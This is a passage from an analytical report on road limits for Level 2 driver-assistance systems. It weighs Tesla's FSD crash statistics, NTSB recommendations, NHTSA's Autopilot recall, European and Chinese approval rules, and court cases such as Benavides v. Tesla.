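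His figures support the opposite conclusion once mileage is included. Crashes off highways grew about 10 percent more than crashes on highways, but miles off highways grew about 29 percent more, so the crash rate off highways fell by about 15 percent relative to the highway rate. This calculation is rough because the crashes include Autopilot and the mileage does not, and the periods differ slightly. The counts also don't support the newsletter's title, because they include no crash rate for people driving by hand.

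### Tesla's own crash rates

Tesla has data on both crashes and miles, and it publishes rates for North America every quarter. In the twelve months covered by the latest rates, its customers drove 9.48 billion miles with FSD and had 1,579 major collisions, according to Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km*, a French report from October 2026. A collision is major if it sets off an airbag or another restraint. Tesla also counts smaller impacts if they change the car's speed by at least 5 mph within 150 milliseconds.

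| | Miles per major collision | Miles per minor collision |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD on | 6,006,200 | 1,760,823 |
| Tesla driven by hand, with active safety features | 2,031,221 | 685,390 |
| Tesla driven by hand, without them (before 2014) | 845,915 | 285,435 (estimate) |
| US average (estimate) | 660,164 | 225,322 (estimate) |

Tesla's hand-driven cars with active safety features go three times as far between major collisions as the average US car. With FSD on, that distance triples again, which gives Tesla's headline claim of nine times fewer major collisions than the US average. Only the second tripling could be due to FSD.

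The US average is a weak baseline because the average American car is more than 12 years old and lacks many safety features that are now common. The crash definitions also differ. Tesla took its national figure from a federal sample of police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing, whether or not an airbag deployed. This makes human drivers look worse, and the senators point out that Tesla could have used a federal category for airbag crashes. But NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police, which makes human drivers look better.

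Tesla separates highways from other roads, but the federal data have no matching split. Tesla estimated the national rate for each using the ratio from its own hand-driven cars, which have roughly three times as many major collisions per mile off highways as on them. Its claim of six times fewer off-highway collisions than the US average is therefore not based on independent data on how often other Americans crash there.

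### FSD against hand-driven Teslas

Comparing FSD with Teslas driven by hand avoids most of these problems. The road mix still differs, but it explains little of the reported 66 percent gap. Tesla's *Article 39*, a file of evidence that the company compiled for European approval, puts highways at 46 percent of hand-driven miles in North America in 2025. For FSD, the latest share is 58 percent. If other roads are three times as dangerous per mile, this difference alone would make FSD look about 12 percent safer.

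The same file also gives 2025 figures for narrower categories of road. Compared with hand-driven Teslas with active safety features, cars with FSD on had 69 percent fewer major collisions per mile on arterial roads, 50 percent fewer on urban collector roads and 40 percent fewer on local streets. EVwire gives the highway figure as 44.7 percent. These are the best public numbers in favour of letting the driver choose the road. If FSD causes even a quarter of the reduction on city streets, using a geofence to keep it off those streets would increase crashes.

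It is uncertain whether FSD causes the difference in crash rates. Tesla acknowledges that it could not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the driving, and calls the results observational associations. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer, raises a similar objection about "easy miles" in *New Tesla FSD safety data*. Drivers may use FSD when the road is quiet and take over when conditions get worse.

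Another invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that difficult miles produce ten times as many crashes as easy ones, and that they make up 20 percent of hand-driven miles but only 5 percent of FSD miles. If FSD changes nothing, its average rate is still

$$1 - \frac{0.95 + 0.05 \times 10}{0.80 + 0.20 \times 10} \approx 48\%$$

lower. That is about the reduction Tesla reports on urban collector roads. The drivers would have to be quite selective to produce it, but Tesla has not published the data that would rule it out.

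The cars may differ as well. Tesla included only vehicles with its Hardware 4 computer in the FSD group, but its definition of the manually driven group has no such limit, so that group probably includes older cars with weaker emergency braking. People who pay for FSD may also drive differently from people who don't.

Koopman and the senators also criticise Tesla's time window. Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of impact, while NHTSA uses 30 seconds. If a driver took over from a failing system eight seconds before a crash, Tesla's FSD figures would not include that crash. A 30-second window, however, would count against FSD some crashes caused by mistakes that drivers make after taking over. Tesla could publish rates for both windows to show how much the choice of window affects the results.

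Koopman adds that a severe crash can destroy the car's data link, and that he knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla said it received no data. This is a serious objection to the comparison with federal statistics. Unless FSD's crashes are unusually severe, it matters less for the comparison between FSD and hand-driven Teslas, because such crashes are missing from the data for both groups.

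The North American figures include 1,579 major collisions, so chance is unlikely to distort them much. Chance matters far more in Tesla's European tests, where the company reports no collisions due to FSD in more than 793,000 miles. Hand-driven Teslas in North America would be expected to have 0.4 major collisions over that distance, so a result of zero is very little evidence of how safe FSD is, especially since Tesla's own test drivers were supervising.

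Claims for geofenced systems need the same scrutiny. Koopman cites a claim that Super Cruise drivers had covered 700 million hands-free miles with no at-fault crashes. According to Tesla's November 2025 figures, manually driven Teslas appear to have had one major collision, regardless of fault, every 5 million highway miles. At that rate, there would be about 140 over 700 million miles. Either Super Cruise is extraordinarily safe or the result depends on who assigns fault and which crashes GM hears about. A company could attribute nearly any failure of a Level 2 system to the driver.

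### Evidence from insurers

Insurance claims do not depend on a car's data link. The Highway Loss Data Institute, the IIHS's sister organisation, compiles them by make and model. Koopman describes Tesla's record on injury and medical claims as lacklustre, which casts doubt on the idea that even a hand-driven Tesla is three times as safe as the average car. But claims also reflect who buys a car and where they drive it, and they do not separate miles driven with automation on from miles driven with it off. They are therefore useful for checking Tesla's comparison with other cars, but are a poor test of FSD itself.

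A more direct test is to compare crash rates for the same or similar models with and without partial automation. An IIHS study by Cicchino (2024), summarised by the NTSB, did this for Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. Some of the cars had Level 2 systems, and the others had only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking. After adjusting for factors such as headlight quality and visibility, the IIHS found that the Level 2 cars did not crash less. It concluded that partial automation is mainly a convenience.

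This is good evidence that those systems did not bring a large overall benefit, but a small one could easily go undetected. If a car's automation runs for a tenth of its miles, all on freeways, those miles produce only 4 percent of its crashes at the human crash rates in the road-mix example. Halving those crashes would reduce the car's total by 2 percent, and researchers would need about 20,000 crashes in each group to detect that reliably. If a system made freeway driving somewhat more dangerous, the harm would be just as hard to detect.

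The study is also about older systems that did much less than FSD, and it did not compare geofenced systems with open ones.

### What a fair comparison would need

None of these figures compares a geofenced system with an open one on the same roads. To do that, researchers would need the following from each manufacturer, in the same format:

- miles driven with the automation on and off, by type of road, weather and light;
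- all crashes above a fixed severity over those miles, detected automatically, with the automation's status at both 5 and 30 seconds before impact;
- the software version, and whether the car was inside its stated domain;
- the model year and safety equipment of each car, and an anonymous code linking trips by the same car.

The senators asked NHTSA to require several of these, including mileage, road type and operating conditions. The code would let researchers compare the same owner's driving with and without automation, which removes differences between buyers. However, drivers would still tend to switch the system on when driving is easy.

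GM could avoid that problem by using its own records, because it has repeatedly added roads to the Super Cruise map. Researchers could count every crash by equipped cars on the new roads, whether or not Super Cruise was on, for a year before and a year after the roads were added. They would compare the change in crashes with the change on similar roads that GM had not yet added. Drivers' choices about when to use the system could not distort the result, because the count would cover all their driving on those roads. Detecting a 20 percent change would take at least 200 crashes in each period, and more to allow for chance variation on the comparison roads.

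Tesla could run the opposite test by making FSD unavailable on a random selection of city streets for a few months. If FSD subscribers then had more crashes on those streets, the geofence would be causing crashes, and if they had fewer, it would be preventing them.

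## Who sets and checks the limits: regulators and courts

No US rule governs where a Level 2 system may run. Michael Graham, the NTSB's vice chair, said in 2026 that there are no clear government safety standards for these systems, so each carmaker's version can vary greatly (Fortune, 2026). Manufacturers face pressure from safety recommendations, recalls, lawsuits and advertising law, and in Europe and China also from rules that a car must meet before it goes on sale. Few of these measures restrict where drivers can use the automation.

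| Measure | Limit on where the system runs | Better checks on attention | Clearer marketing | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB requests, 2017 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| NTSB requests, 2026 | Maximum speeds only | Yes | No | No |
| Recall of Tesla's Autopilot, 2023 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| UN Regulation 171 | Limits that the maker declares | Yes | Yes | Yes, before sale |
| China's draft standard, 2025 | Limits that the maker declares | Yes | Under a separate order | Once in force |
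| *Benavides* verdict, 2025 | No | No | No | Damages only |
| California's case over product names | No | No | Yes | In one state |

### The requests of 2017

When the NTSB finished its Williston investigation in September 2017, its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that Autopilot had given the driver "far too much leeway" to divert his attention, according to Fortune (2017). He also objected that Tesla had let the driver use the system outside the environment it was designed for. The agency addressed both complaints in requests to the six manufacturers it identified as selling cars with Level 2 systems: BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Tesla, Volkswagen and Volvo. It asked them to build in safeguards that limit the automation to the conditions it was designed for (H-17-41) and to find better ways of sensing whether the driver is engaged (H-17-42). It also asked NHTSA to develop a method of verifying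 that manufacturers had built in the safeguards (H-17-38).

Five manufacturers described the steps they were taking on the NTSB's recommendation H-17-41. Tesla never officially responded, and in 2020 the NTSB classified its silence as an unacceptable response and repeated the request. H-17-41 still appears to be open. The agency's web summary, *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, lists it beside a note that a recommendation closed on September 15, 2024, but the note follows the number of a companion request, H-17-43, and seems to refer only to that request.

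NHTSA turned down H-17-38 twice. In its first reply, NHTSA (2018) said it had "no current plans" to develop such a method and would use its powers if it found a trend of safety defects. It pointed to its voluntary guidance, which it had written for Levels 3 to 5 but thought could partly apply to Level 2. It then asked the NTSB to close the request as acceptably answered. The NTSB refused and repeated the request after the Mountain View investigation.

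NHTSA still listed H-17-38, now nine years old, as an open recommendation in June 2026. That list was out of date, since it also included recommendations the NTSB had closed in March, but the NTSB had not marked H-17-38 as closed in its own summary in August either.

### Why NHTSA would not check

NHTSA gave its fullest argument in its second refusal, in June 2020. It called the goal "complex, resource-intensive, potentially impractical" and unlikely to change the technology on sale (NHTSA, 2020). An ODD has many dimensions, from speed to road surface, and at Level 2 the agency expects an attentive driver to manage them. Systems also differ widely between manufacturers, and a software update can change them overnight.

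NHTSA also raised a legal difficulty. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the law requires those standards to be objective and practicable. A rule that automation may run only in "suitable" conditions would not meet that requirement, because two engineers could disagree about whether a car complied.

Its last objection was that a system geofenced to mapped roads would not switch on at a test track, so testers could not safely try out its speed range or its behaviour in difficult situations.

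These are real obstacles to one test covering every system and every condition, which is what NHTSA said it could not see a practical way to develop. The NTSB had asked for something that could be much simpler. To check a limit on road type, a tester can take the manufacturer's stated ODD, drive to roads outside it and try to switch the automation on. The geofence is then the thing being tested and no longer gets in the way. If the system refuses at all of $n$ randomly chosen places, the tester can be 95 percent confident that it would wrongly engage at no more than a share

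$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

of such places. With 300 refusals, that is 1 percent. A small team could make 300 attempts in a few weeks and repeat some of them after each major update. Weather would be far harder to test this way, because nobody can order fog.

Checking the software against the manual would have caught the 2017 version of Autopilot, where the two did not match. But a carmaker could still pass by claiming a wide ODD, as Tesla now does for FSD. To detect an ODD that is too wide, NHTSA would have to judge whether the manufacturer's tests justify it, which takes far more expertise than testing whether the system switches on at a given place.

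### What the NTSB asks for now

After the two BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB wrote to the Department of Transportation, NHTSA and Ford. In its letters, dated April 14, 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked the department to issue comprehensive guidelines for Level 2 systems. They should cover four matters:

- running emergency braking, speed limiting and driver monitoring together with the automation;
- designing the automation so that it keeps the driver involved;
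- reducing complacency and misuse;
- setting maximum speeds according to what the whole system can handle.

Speed is the only part of an ODD mentioned in this list. The NTSB praised Ford's geofence in the same investigation but did not ask the department to make geofences standard. Both crashes happened inside a geofenced area, which may explain the change of emphasis.

The NTSB also asked for guidelines rather than binding rules. It cites as a precedent NHTSA's voluntary 2013 guidelines on distracting electronics in cars, which the industry accepted as a reference. The San Antonio crash shows a weakness in that precedent. The 2013 guidelines recommend that no single look away from the road last longer than two seconds. Each of the Ford driver's last three looks at the screen was within that limit, yet he hardly watched the road.

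The NTSB wants NHTSA to set binding requirements for new Level 2 cars. These cars would need the same driver-monitoring improvements that the NTSB requested from Ford. They would also have to record whether the automation was available, whether it was on and whether the car had refused to engage it.

Records of refusals would help investigators judge system-enforced limits. If someone crashed while driving by hand just outside a geofence, investigators could tell whether the driver had tried to switch the automation on and been refused.

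The NTSB marked NHTSA's response to the recording request as unacceptable on the day it made the request, because the request replaced similar ones on which NHTSA had not acted since 2017. The NTSB is more hopeful about driver monitoring. In July 2025, NHTSA staff told NTSB investigators that they had enough expertise to write performance standards themselves, after SAE International had shown little interest in helping. NHTSA presented some early research that November but had made no regulatory progress by March 2026.

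Europe is further ahead than the United States. Since 2024, the EU has required new models to have systems that warn distracted drivers, and the rule has covered all new cars since July 2026. Euro NCAP also tests how cruise control responds to a stationary vehicle at up to 130 km/h (81 mph). No American rating programme tests this, so none would have exposed the speed cut-off in Ford's cruise control.

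### The recall of two million Teslas

NHTSA's main tool is its power over safety defects, and it was slow to use that power against Autopilot. It opened an investigation in June 2016, after the Williston crash, and closed it in January 2017 without identifying a defect. The NTSB later criticised NHTSA for describing how the car sensed hands on the wheel without evaluating whether this kept drivers engaged. NHTSA had also noted that Autopilot would run on any type of road, but had not assessed the consequences or used Tesla's data to find out how often drivers went outside the ODD. When the NTSB asked Tesla for any analysis of drivers' habits, Tesla's lawyer replied that the company had none.

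In 2020, the NTSB asked NHTSA to look again, this time at whether use outside the ODD posed an unreasonable risk. That June, NHTSA replied that it had not found that a defect investigation of Autopilot was warranted. It opened one 14 months later (on August 13, 2021, according to Teslarati). That investigation became EA22-002, the review of 956 crashes.

NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other companies' Level 2 systems. In its summary of the evidence, it called Tesla an industry outlier for "mismatching a weak driver engagement system with Autopilot's permissive operating capabilities". A manufacturer can correct such a mismatch by monitoring drivers more closely or by allowing the automation in fewer places.

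Tesla chose to monitor drivers more closely. NHTSA began presenting its concerns to the company on October 16, 2023, and on December 12 Tesla filed recall 23V838, which covered 2,031,220 cars. The company conceded that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes the remedy, a five-part software update.

| Problem | What the update changed |
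|---|---|
| Drivers did not realise that the steering had switched off | An optional setting starts Autopilot with one pull of the stalk. An accidental override then cancels cruise control as well as steering, so the car slows noticeably |
| Autopilot could run off the highway | Stricter attention checks on the approach to traffic controls |
| Drivers stopped paying attention immediately after switching on | Closer monitoring in the first moments |
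| Drivers stopped paying attention later | A one-week suspension after three or five strikeouts, depending on whether a cabin camera is available |
| Warnings were easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y only |

The second row concerns road choice. Tesla listed the use of Autopilot off the highway as a problem, then left it available there and asked drivers to pay more attention. Neither Tesla nor NHTSA appears to have published a reason. The most likely explanation is how Tesla defined the defect. If the defect is that the controls do not prevent misuse by drivers, better control of drivers is enough to fix it. That definition also matched what Tesla had told the NTSB about drivers choosing the operating environment. In a US recall, the manufacturer proposes the remedy, and NHTSA can then question whether it is adequate.

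NHTSA describes the off-highway check as applying when the car approaches traffic controls. That check would probably not have helped in either Florida crash, because neither Tesla had a light or a stop sign ahead of it. At Williston, the truck turned across the highway at a junction without controls, and at Delray Beach the stop sign faced the truck. The recall text that Teslarati quotes may be broader, adding checks whenever Autopilot is on outside controlled-access highways. The closer monitoring after the driver switches Autopilot on might have mattered more at Delray Beach, where the driver had started the automated steering only ten seconds before the impact.

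On April 25, 2024, the day it published its findings on the 956 crashes, NHTSA opened a follow-up inquiry, RQ24009, into whether the recall update had worked. The agency already knew of 20 crashes in cars that had the update. According to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), the inquiry also covers use "in environments the system is not designed for".

Those 20 crashes divide among NHTSA's three categories almost exactly as the earlier ones did.

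| Type of crash | Before the update (467) | After the update (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the car hit something in its path | 45% | 45% |
| Car lost grip | 31% | 30% |
| Driver accidentally cancelled the steering | 24% | 25% |

If the update had been especially good at preventing one type, that type's share should have fallen, but the sample is too small to support firm conclusions. If the update had halved the accidental cancellations and changed nothing else, about three of the 20 crashes would have been of that type. NHTSA counted five, a difference that chance could easily explain. The shares also cannot show whether crashes of all types became less frequent per mile. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update, which would allow that calculation, but no result appears to be public.

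The agency's other findings are more damaging. When its testers covered the cabin camera, they could not identify any difference in when the old and new software began giving warnings. The single-pull setting, meant to prevent confusion about whether the car was steering, was off by default in cars that received the update, and drivers could change it while driving. Tesla had since changed the sensitivity of the closer monitoring that occurs after a driver switches the system on. It had also released separate updates for cars that lost grip on wet roads and for collisions in turn lanes, and NHTSA wanted to know why these were not part of the recall.

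By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or 98.8 percent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Recalls that require a workshop visit rarely reach such a high share. But software updates deliver an ineffective remedy just as quickly, which makes it all the more important that the software is right.

As of early December 2026, more than two and a half years after opening RQ24009, NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion. The query excludes Full Self-Driving, so any finding would mainly concern a product that Tesla is dropping. NHTSA is examining Full Self-Driving separately, including how it behaves in poor visibility.

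Defect powers can work faster when the fault is narrow. NHTSA investigated Tesla's "actually smart summon" feature, which moves a parked car by remote control, after cars hit gates, garage doors and other parked vehicles. It closed the case in April 2026 because the damage was minor and Tesla had improved the software, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*. Engineers could fix the summon software by finding the obstacles it missed, but the disagreement over Autopilot was about how much to rely on the driver, which a software team cannot settle alone.

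### Approval before sale

In most of Europe, a manufacturer must get an authority's approval before selling a type of car. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, sets the rules for Level 2 systems, which it calls driver control assistance systems. Regulation 157, discussed earlier, applies to Level 3.

Under Regulation 171, manufacturers declare the "system boundaries" within which their systems are designed to assist, so there is no single domain for every car. They also explain to the authority how the car responds when it detects that it has crossed a boundary. This is close to a system-enforced limit, but it depends on what the car can detect. The regulation is more prescriptive about the driver. The car must monitor whether the driver is engaged, escalate its warnings if not, and eventually respond if the driver remains unresponsive. Manufacturers must also avoid misleading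 customers about what the system can do. A single approval therefore covers all three concerns in the table at the start of this section, although the limit on place is the loosest.

FSD did things the regulation did not allow, such as starting manoeuvres by itself on ordinary streets. Tesla therefore sought an exemption under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which covers new technology that existing rules do not permit. The manufacturer has to show that its technology is at least as safe as the rules require. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the supervised system in 2026. Such an exemption initially applies only in the country that grants it, but other EU members can choose to accept it while the European Commission decides whether to authorise it more widely.

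Approval also gives the regulator a say over later changes. Tesla needed the Dutch authority's consent to reduce how far its European cars could exceed the speed limit. In the US, Tesla can release a looser attention check overnight, and NHTSA can object only afterwards. The weakness of the European method is that the authority has to judge the evidence before the public has used the system there, and much of that evidence comes from the manufacturer. Tesla's application relied partly on the North American crash rates whose limitations the previous section described.

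China has moved towards stricter rules since a crash on March 29, 2025 that killed three young women. A Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h (72 mph) with its navigation-assisted driving on, on an expressway in Anhui province where roadworks had closed part of the carriageway. By Xiaomi's account, the car warned of an obstacle and began to slow, and the driver took over about a second later. Within a few seconds the car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h (60 mph).

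The following month, China's industry ministry told carmakers to stop using misleading terms such as "autonomous driving" in advertising for assistance systems. In September 2025, it published a draft mandatory standard for what China calls combined driver assistance, with a proposed start in 2027. Under the draft, a system may engage only within its designed operating conditions and must monitor the driver's hands and eyes.

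On road choice, this is the closest any large market has come to making H-17-41 compulsory. Yet a limit on road type would not have prevented the crash that prompted it, which happened on an expressway, where most carmakers want drivers to use such systems. The car would have had to recognise the roadworks as outside its domain early enough for the driver to respond. At 116 km/h, ten seconds' notice means detecting the closure from about 320 metres away. A standard can require the car to disengage outside its ODD, but this covers roadworks only if the manufacturer has to count them as outside it.

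### Juries and product names

American courts take up the issue after someone has been hurt. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami considered a crash on April 25, 2019, in Key Largo, Florida. The driver of a Model S with Autopilot on was reaching for his dropped phone when the car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction, ran off the end of the road and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

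The victims' lawyers centered their case on road suitability. They argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for controlled-access highways and had chosen not to stop drivers from using it elsewhere, while its chief executive promoted it as better than a human driver. Tesla replied that the driver alone was responsible. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and Tesla said no car of that period would have prevented the crash.

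On August 1, 2025, the jury assigned a third of the blame to Tesla and the rest to the driver, who had already settled with the victims. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and Tesla has said it will appeal.

The jury found that the design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn of the danger. The verdict establishes that a manufacturer can be liable even when the driver was plainly negligent, which weakens the argument that the driver alone is responsible for choosing the road. It does not establish that a Level 2 car needs a geofence, because the jury did not have to say which part of the design was at fault, and the plaintiffs' lawyers had criticised the driver monitoring and the marketing as well as the missing road limit.

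A verdict also makes a design more expensive without prohibiting it. The $243 million verdict comes to about $120 for each of the two million cars in the Autopilot recall. A company could pay that once and leave the design unchanged, but ten such verdicts would make it look cheaper to limit the types of road where the system can be used.

California's case concerned only what Tesla called its products. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses manufacturers and dealers, brought the case in 2022, and an administrative judge heard it in July 2025. The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences for 30 days. In December the department ruled against the names but gave Tesla time to change its marketing. Tesla made the changes and avoided a suspension. In February 2026, Tesla sued the department to have the finding reversed.

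NHTSA had made a similar criticism of "Autopilot", saying that the name suggests drivers are not in control, while other companies use words such as "assist" or "team". A clearer name may make some drivers more careful, though nobody has measured by how much. A new name could have done little at Mountain View, where the driver had already seen Autopilot steer towards the barrier and corrected it. California's order does not change the software, so a driver can switch on the renamed system in the same places as before.

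### Fixed rules or action on defects

A sound argument for NHTSA's preference for acting on defects is that a rule written too early can ban a design that would have saved lives. If the agency had confined Level 2 systems to limited-access highways in 2017, Tesla could not have offered FSD on city streets. Tesla reports fewer major collisions there with FSD on than when people drive its cars manually, and some of that difference may be real.

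When a regulator waits for a clear pattern of crashes, more crashes also happen before it acts. Seven years and seven months passed between the Williston crash and the recall. Among the crashes that NHTSA examined from January 2018 to August 2023, those in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit something in its path killed 14 people. A road limit would not have prevented all of those deaths.

The choice can be put as a comparison. Let $q_h$ be the probability that a permissive design is harmful, $H$ the harm it then does each year, and $T_d$ the years it takes to prove a defect and fix it. If the design is in fact beneficial, let $B$ be the yearly benefit that a ban would forgo and $T_r$ the years it takes to relax a mistaken rule. Banning the design in advance is better when

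$$q_h\,H\,T_d > (1-q_h)\,B\,T_r.$$

In an invented case, a design has a 30 percent chance of being harmful. It would cause ten deaths a year if harmful and save four lives a year if beneficial. The expected loss is 3.0 lives a year if regulators allow the design and 2.8 if they ban it. These are nearly equal, so the better choice depends on which mistake takes longer to correct. If the defect process takes more than seven years and regulators can reliably revise their rules in five, the ban is better. Federal rules often last much longer than five years, which is the best reason to be wary of writing one road limit for every car.

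NHTSA could have avoided much of the delay over Autopilot under existing law. Under the agency's 2016 enforcement guidance, a system may be an unreasonable risk if it fails to account for foreseeable situations in which a distracted driver must retake control. The guidance calls for analyzing risks before they cause injuries. NHTSA could have applied it in 2017 without a new rule or a long list of crashes. The NTSB called the agency's approach "misguided" because it waited for problems to occur, and the record on Autopilot supports that criticism.

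The case for fixed rules is strongest where a test can be objective and a mistaken rule would do little harm. NHTSA has written such a rule for automatic emergency braking, and its requirements cover a stationary vehicle ahead at highway speed and at night, the circumstances of both BlueCruise crashes. Driver monitoring is also a good candidate for a fixed rule, because Euro NCAP has shown that testers can measure it, and requiring better monitoring would not keep any useful system off the road. Requirements to record engagement and refusals would do even less harm if they proved mistaken.

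Road limits are harder to write into a rule, because the right limit depends on the system. Regulation 171 and the Chinese draft have manufacturers declare a domain and build the car to respect it, which avoids banning a capable system along with a poor one. But a declared domain protects the public only if an authority can reject it. The Dutch authority can refuse approval until it is satisfied with the evidence. To reject a domain, NHTSA would first need the right to see a manufacturer's evidence before the cars are on the road, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles.
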